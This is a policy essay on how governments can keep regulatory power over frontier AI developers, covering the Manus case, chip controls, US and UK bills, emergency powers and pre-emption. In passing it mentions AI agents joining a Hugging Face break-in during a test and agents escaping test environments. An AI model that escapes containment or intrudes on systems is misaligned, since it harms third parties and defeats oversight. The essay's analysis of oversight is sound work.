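On 27 April 2026, after a security review, China prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and ordered the parties to undo it. Beijing feared that promising companies would take their technology and talent to the United States, according to Lim (2026), in *Beijing blocks US$2 billion sale of Singapore-based Manus to Meta*. The Straits Times' *What China’s blocking of Manus deal means for its AI start-ups* quotes analysts who took the order to mean that China would claim authority over strategic technology developed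 in China, even if the company later registered elsewhere.

The order worked. Meta and Manus separated their operations in May, and the founders and earlier investors, including the Chinese company Tencent, bought back Meta's shares at the original $2 billion valuation. The Business Times' *Manus eyes US$4 billion value in first round since Meta breakup* reported that regulators blocked an attempt to bring in new investors at that stage because they wanted the deal reversed exactly as it had been made. The Chinese state media outlet Global Times reported in *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound* that Manus declared itself independent again on 1 September and announced later that month that it was building a team for the Chinese market.

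China could do this partly because the company had not moved everything abroad. According to Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars*, Beijing had reportedly restricted two co-founders from travelling abroad, though they later appeared at a product launch in Singapore. Meta had other reasons not to defy Beijing, which controls access to a large advertising market and many suppliers.

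The Manus case is of limited use for judging frontier developers because Manus does not train its own underlying models. China was also acting to protect its technology rather than to oversee safety. Few democracies would use travel bans on founders to win a regulatory dispute.

Harsh measures against exit may also cause people to leave sooner. The Straits Times concludes that Chinese founders who want foreign money may now set up abroad from the first day, before the technology exists. A government that uses such measures might therefore lose future companies even if it keeps its current ones.

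### Which governments have leverage

The United States has the strongest position because it has several kinds of leverage. The leading Western developers are American companies, most of their staff work in the country, and the government can restrict exports of both chips and models. But export controls are security powers and, though strong, are not suited to routine oversight, such as checking whether a developer has tested its monitoring properly.

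China also has strong security powers and its own market, but it depends on advanced chips that the United States tries to restrict. The EU's leverage comes mainly from its market, so it is strong over companies that want to sell there but much weaker over models that they keep for internal use or sell only elsewhere. California has the companies' offices and staff, and its attorney general has shown that control over a charity's assets can matter as much as a safety law.

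Control over chips may give regulators leverage even over a developer that sells nothing in their country. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies in the world, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each controlled good used in nuclear technology. He proposes that governments let only companies that accept oversight accumulate large numbers of advanced chips, and that countries without certified rules be barred from importing them. A developer could not escape such a system by moving to a country with no rules, because it could not get the chips there.

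Belfield's proposal needs cooperation from the few governments that control the supply chain, above all the United States. It also depends on the most capable models continuing to need enormous amounts of computing power. He acknowledges that better algorithms, or ways of spreading training across many smaller sites, would weaken the case for the proposal. It would also do little about chips that companies already have.

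### What a middle-sized country can do

Complying with a demanding rule can cost a developer more than it earns in a country such as Britain or Canada. The country can reduce that cost by asking for material the developer already produces for another regulator. If a safety report costs $60 million to prepare from scratch but only $1 million to adapt from the version sent to Brussels, a developer that makes $40 million a year in profit in the country would lose more by leaving than by adapting the report. The country gives up some independence this way, because its requirements will have the same gaps as the EU's.

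Countries can also act together. If five markets worth $40 million each adopted the same rule, and a developer had to accept it in all of them or leave them all, it would risk losing $200 million. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November asked them to support it. Uuk also relays a *Financial Times* report that the EU has renewed its push for a global agreement, hoping that the Democrats' victory in both houses of Congress will make one easier. The strength of a joint rule depends on its members' willingness to lose a product for a while, and any of them could be tempted to make a separate deal.

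A few smaller countries have leverage through the chip supply chain. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government can refuse export licences for them. But this leverage is too blunt for ordinary regulation, because withholding a machine from a chipmaker in Taiwan would hurt many companies that had nothing to do with a developer's safety tests.

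Expertise can attract developers, as AISI's does, but Britain's loss of access in September 2026 showed that a larger ally can interfere. A middle-sized country therefore needs some powers that do not depend on the developer staying. It could require its hospitals, banks and power companies to report attacks by AI agents, and set conditions on which models they may use for sensitive work. These organisations can't easily leave the country, and their reports would help officials decide what to ask the developer.

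## How can a regulator's powers keep up with the technology and outlast a change of government?

A regulator can lose power over a developer even if the developer moves nothing abroad. The developer's products may change until the law no longer fits them, or a new government may take away the regulator's powers. The remedies for these two problems can conflict, because a detailed statute is hard for a hostile president to undo but also hard for a sympathetic agency to update.

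### How quickly powers go out of date

New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027, 22 months later. If frontier capabilities double every four months, as AISI estimated in 2026, they would grow over those 22 months by a factor of

2^(22 ÷ 4) ≈ 45

At the earlier rate of one doubling every eight months, the factor would be about 7 instead of 45. The real figure may lie in between, because the pace seems to have changed. Estimates like this usually track the length of the tasks a model can complete, so 45-fold growth doesn't make a model 45 times as dangerous, but growth on that scale is more than enough to change what a regulator needs to test. The EU moved much more slowly, taking more than five years to get from the Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, to enforceable powers over frontier developers.

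Politicians can remove a power much faster than that. CAISI began under an executive order President Biden issued in 2023, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. The unit survived in a new form, but developers no longer had to tell the government about their largest training runs.

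Companies and governments also change their positions. CSIS notes that OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, and that the federal government later opposed states' attempts to regulate them. By late 2026, members of Congress from both parties were proposing stricter rules than either party had supported a year earlier.

### Rules that can change without a new law

Legislators can let companies or officials fill in the details of a law, so the details can change without another vote. This usually leaves companies less certain about what the law requires, or makes decisions less accountable to voters.

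*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes one approach, in which the law requires a company to study its own risks and write a plan for controlling them, instead of prescribing equipment or limiting results. The regulator can review the plan. American seafood processors, for example, must identify the points where food could become unsafe, decide how to control each one, and keep records for inspectors. Coglianese and Lazer recommend this approach where companies differ too much for one method to suit them all and the regulator cannot easily measure the result.

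California and New York regulate frontier developers largely through published safety frameworks. A developer that starts selling agents can add them to its framework within weeks. But the developer also decides which risks to plan for, and it may write a plan that changes little. Lori Bennear's 2007 study of 14 American states that required factories to plan how to pollute less found that these factories cut their toxic releases more than others did. The effect faded after about six years, perhaps because the factories had by then made the easy improvements.

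Officials can make such plans less vague by specifying what they must contain at a minimum. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would have given a new under secretary of commerce 180 days to set these minimum contents for AI frameworks, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

A law that uses a compute threshold to decide which models it covers also becomes outdated as better methods let developers train dangerous models with less computing. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company instead of the model. A law that covers any company spending, say, $1 billion a year on AI research would still apply if that company trained a dangerous model with less computing.

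Financial thresholds also have gaps. The Great American AI Act, a draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act in June, covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, while the state laws place some duties on smaller ones, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* pointed out. The draft would not have covered a start-up that had raised billions but had no revenue.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would go furthest in regulating companies. Any AI company worth at least $1 billion would need Congress to approve its right to operate, and to renew that approval every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). This would give elected politicians direct control, but a company could lose its charter because the majority disliked its chief executive. The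 proposal is a framework without bill text, and it does not define "AI company".

A legislature can also let an agency update a threshold. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a cautious version of this in a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. The energy secretary could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. Such a resolution normally needs the president's signature, so one unsympathetic president could keep the old definition in place for years. In the EU, the Commission can change the AI Act's threshold itself unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months. This is faster, but a company planning next year's training run cannot be sure whether the run will exceed the threshold.

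### Powers that begin with an event

Some powers apply only after an event specified in law, such as the theft of a model. Companies then know that officials will not intervene on a whim, and the law does not have to predict which models will be dangerous. But drafters tend to define these events with the last incident in mind, and may describe even that incident badly.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and let the department order a slowdown or shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) noted that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside "structured testing". The break-in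 began during a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

The July FRONTIER Act defined incidents more broadly. Three of the four kinds it listed required no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on LessWrong. Loss of control was one of the four, so a developer would probably have had to report the break-in within 72 hours. Broader definitions produce more false alarms, but officials can ignore a trivial report more easily than they can discover an incident nobody reported.

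Emergency orders raise the question of who decides whether there is an emergency. In June, officials made that decision themselves when they used export controls against Fable 5. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day.

Anthropic has since circulated its own draft bill, which would make such orders much harder to obtain. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that a model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. No other part of the government could suspend a model, which would presumably prevent a repeat of what happened in June.

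Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but officials would struggle to prove their case in time. They might know that AI agents were escaping from a test environment without being able to show what the agents would do next. In urgent cases, American judges can already grant a temporary restraining order before hearing the other side. The order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. An AI regulator could be allowed to issue a similarly short order itself, but be required to justify any extension in court.

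### The American proposals of late 2026

California, New York and Illinois have already passed their laws, but nothing in this table was law in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Status | Who would examine models | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (US House) | Discussion draft, 2 December | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding safety standards; limits on the growth of capabilities; emergency orders |
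| MONITOR Act (US Senate) | New bill from Senator Adam Schiff | Private verification organisations | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (US House) | Outline of 19 November, revising the July bill | Private verification organisations | Blocking dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| California report | Recommendations, 18 November | Independent monitors in laboratories | Mandatory standards; a cap on AI's self-improvement; emergency shutdowns |

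*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an issue of the newsletter Transformer, reports that all three federal proposals would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues, who favour stronger regulation, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

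The MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model before release. Its default is the clearest of the three, because a model stays off the market until it gets a licence. Under OpenAI's plan, by contrast, a developer could go ahead whenever the agency missed its deadline. However, an understaffed licensing office under the MONITOR Act could hold up safe models for months, and companies would blame the regulator.

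The revised FRONTIER Act would leave companies the most freedom. It also adds a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems train more capable successors with little human involvement.

Only the SAFE AI Act would let officials control the speed of development directly. Under the Act, CAISI could make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what they put into development, such as computing power. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, and so in effect forbid fully automated AI research.

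A limit of this kind could stay useful as the technology changes, because it would apply whatever methods a developer used. But it would be hard to enforce, because CAISI would have to measure growth in capabilities, and evaluators still disagree about how to test even a single model. CAISI could measure computing power more easily, but better algorithms get more capability from the same amount.

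On 30 November Dario Amodei suggested a simpler limit. He urged Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to train its successors, so that researchers would have time to test it and improve security. He also said Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Officials could check a waiting period largely from dates and access logs. The difficult cases would arise when engineers use the new model for everyday programming and some of that code ends up in the next one.

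The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months later. If Congress passed the Act in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. At AISI's faster rate, capabilities would have grown about 23-fold by then. A new president could take office in January 2029, so the regulator would have had about six months to show that its main powers worked. Some delay is unavoidable while CAISI hires staff and writes standards, but Congress could bring forward the simplest duties, such as reporting an escape or preserving logs, which require little preparation from companies.

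California may act sooner. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, regard the states as the best hope for fast action. They say that Governor Newsom commissioned the report and that his successor, Xavier Becerra, said he would work with the legislature from January to carry out its recommendations. Most of the companies' staff are in California, so the state's monitors could enter laboratories that a regulator in Brussels or London cannot easily visit. But the state would need people able to judge when self-improvement had gone too far, and it would have to compete with the same companies to hire them.

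### Britain's choice between a new regulator and an existing bill

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to SCL, the proposed regulator would be separate from AISI and could pause high-risk training and testing, block releases, and suspend services already in use. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment, so Parliament would not have to amend the law for each generation of models.

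The committee would also have ministers decide how much risk society should accept, AISI supply technical evidence, and the regulator enforce the requirements. Voters would then know to blame ministers if a limit was too loose. Keeping AISI out of enforcement might also preserve some of developers' candour with it, although they would become more guarded if AISI passed everything it learned to the regulator.

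The government has been more cautious. On 12 October it said it would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities. It also said it would look at how to identify and report near misses. AISI was again evaluating the latest models, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Narayan, the AI minister, promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

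Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, criticised the plans in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*. She said they contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Even incident reporting was only under consideration, and might apply only to the organisations that agents attacked.

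Polo's description of the announcement is accurate. The government has a practical reason to use the cyber bill, because it is already in the House of Lords and a new bill could take another year or more. Reports from victims would also be useful, since Hugging Face disclosed its break-in before OpenAI knew who was responsible. But a hospital can't report an agent that escaped inside a developer's network and never reached the hospital, so ministers would hear about that escape only if developers had a duty to report it.

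### What keeps a power in place

A statute protects a regulator better than an executive order does, because a new president cannot repeal it alone, but passing one is difficult. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November's elections. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes usually required to end debate on a bill. Trump has suggested that existing powers are adequate. If he vetoed a bill, overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives with every member voting, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House.

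Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, suggests that Congress could still pass narrower measures that both parties like, such as whistleblower protection, or attach AI provisions to must-pass bills. The hurdles that make a law hard to pass also protect it afterwards, because a future president who disliked it would need both houses to repeal it, usually with the votes of 60 senators.

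A president can leave a law in place but stop using it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates American banks and lenders, has its powers set in statute. In 2010 Congress also arranged for the Federal Reserve to fund the bureau on request, outside the annual budget. In February 2025 the bureau's new acting director declined to request money for the next quarter and told staff to stop most of their work. Congress later cut the maximum the bureau could request by almost half.

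Automatic payment, like the fees that fund DIGIT in New York, would have been safer than payment on request, though a governor could still appoint someone who spent the money badly. Jayapal's proposed charter authority would also be funded by fees.

Overlapping authority gives some protection against an inactive regulator. State attorneys general can enforce much of the federal law on consumer finance, so lenders still faced possible lawsuits when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew. If CAISI stopped examining developers, California and New York could still enforce their own laws. But developers would face some duplicate requests in ordinary years, and each regulator might assume that another was watching.

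Politicians are also less likely to abandon a popular regulator. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That poll combined two issues, so some of these voters may have cared more about electricity bills than about escaped AI agents. Support for safety rules in general may also fade once a particular rule delays a product that people want. Voters have a better reason to defend a regulator that publishes its findings.

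### Should federal law override state laws?

Congress can override state laws, a power known as pre-emption. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could displace the California, New York and Illinois laws. The July FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting. The November revision would instead keep state laws that protect the public more and override weaker ones. None of the three federal proposals current in December would override stronger state laws.

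Supporters of pre-emption want companies to follow one set of rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued in December that inconsistent requirements burden smaller businesses most and could lead some services to withdraw from difficult states. Another argument is that if every developer followed California's rules everywhere, Californians would be setting policy for people in Ohio who could not vote on it. Catastrophic risks also cross state lines, and the federal government has the intelligence agencies and classified laboratories needed to study them.

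Republican support has also depended on pre-emption. Representative Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to back a bill that overrode state laws before Lori Trahan agreed, according to the Institute for Law & AI. By October many Democrats considered the resulting bill unacceptable because of pre-emption, while the policy analyst Adam Thierer said there could be no compromise without it (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, who welcomed the room it leaves for states to set their own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

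Opponents point out that the states acted when Congress did not. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told the same panel as Schruers that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and that states need to respond as risks change. Fiefia would still leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, so his argument supports state laws on fraud and deepfakes more than it supports state regulation of frontier models.

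A patchwork of state laws is also less of a burden for frontier developers than for most businesses. The main state laws apply to a few very large companies, and California's and New York's are so alike that a developer can use most of one safety framework in both states. This could change if California adopts its November report and starts issuing shutdown orders, because a company can't easily shut down a model only in California, where its engineers work, and keep running it in the other 49 states.

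OpenAI's pre-emption plan, which it calls "reverse federalism", would have Congress copy the state laws into federal law before overriding them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). This would preserve today's duties, but states could not add to them when the technology changed. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center would have Congress match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts between state and federal rules.

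Congress could also set one federal standard and let state attorneys general enforce it, as they can in consumer finance. Developers would have a single set of rules, and states could still bring cases if a president lost interest in enforcement. But if the standard missed a new danger, the states would have to wait for the federal government to update it.
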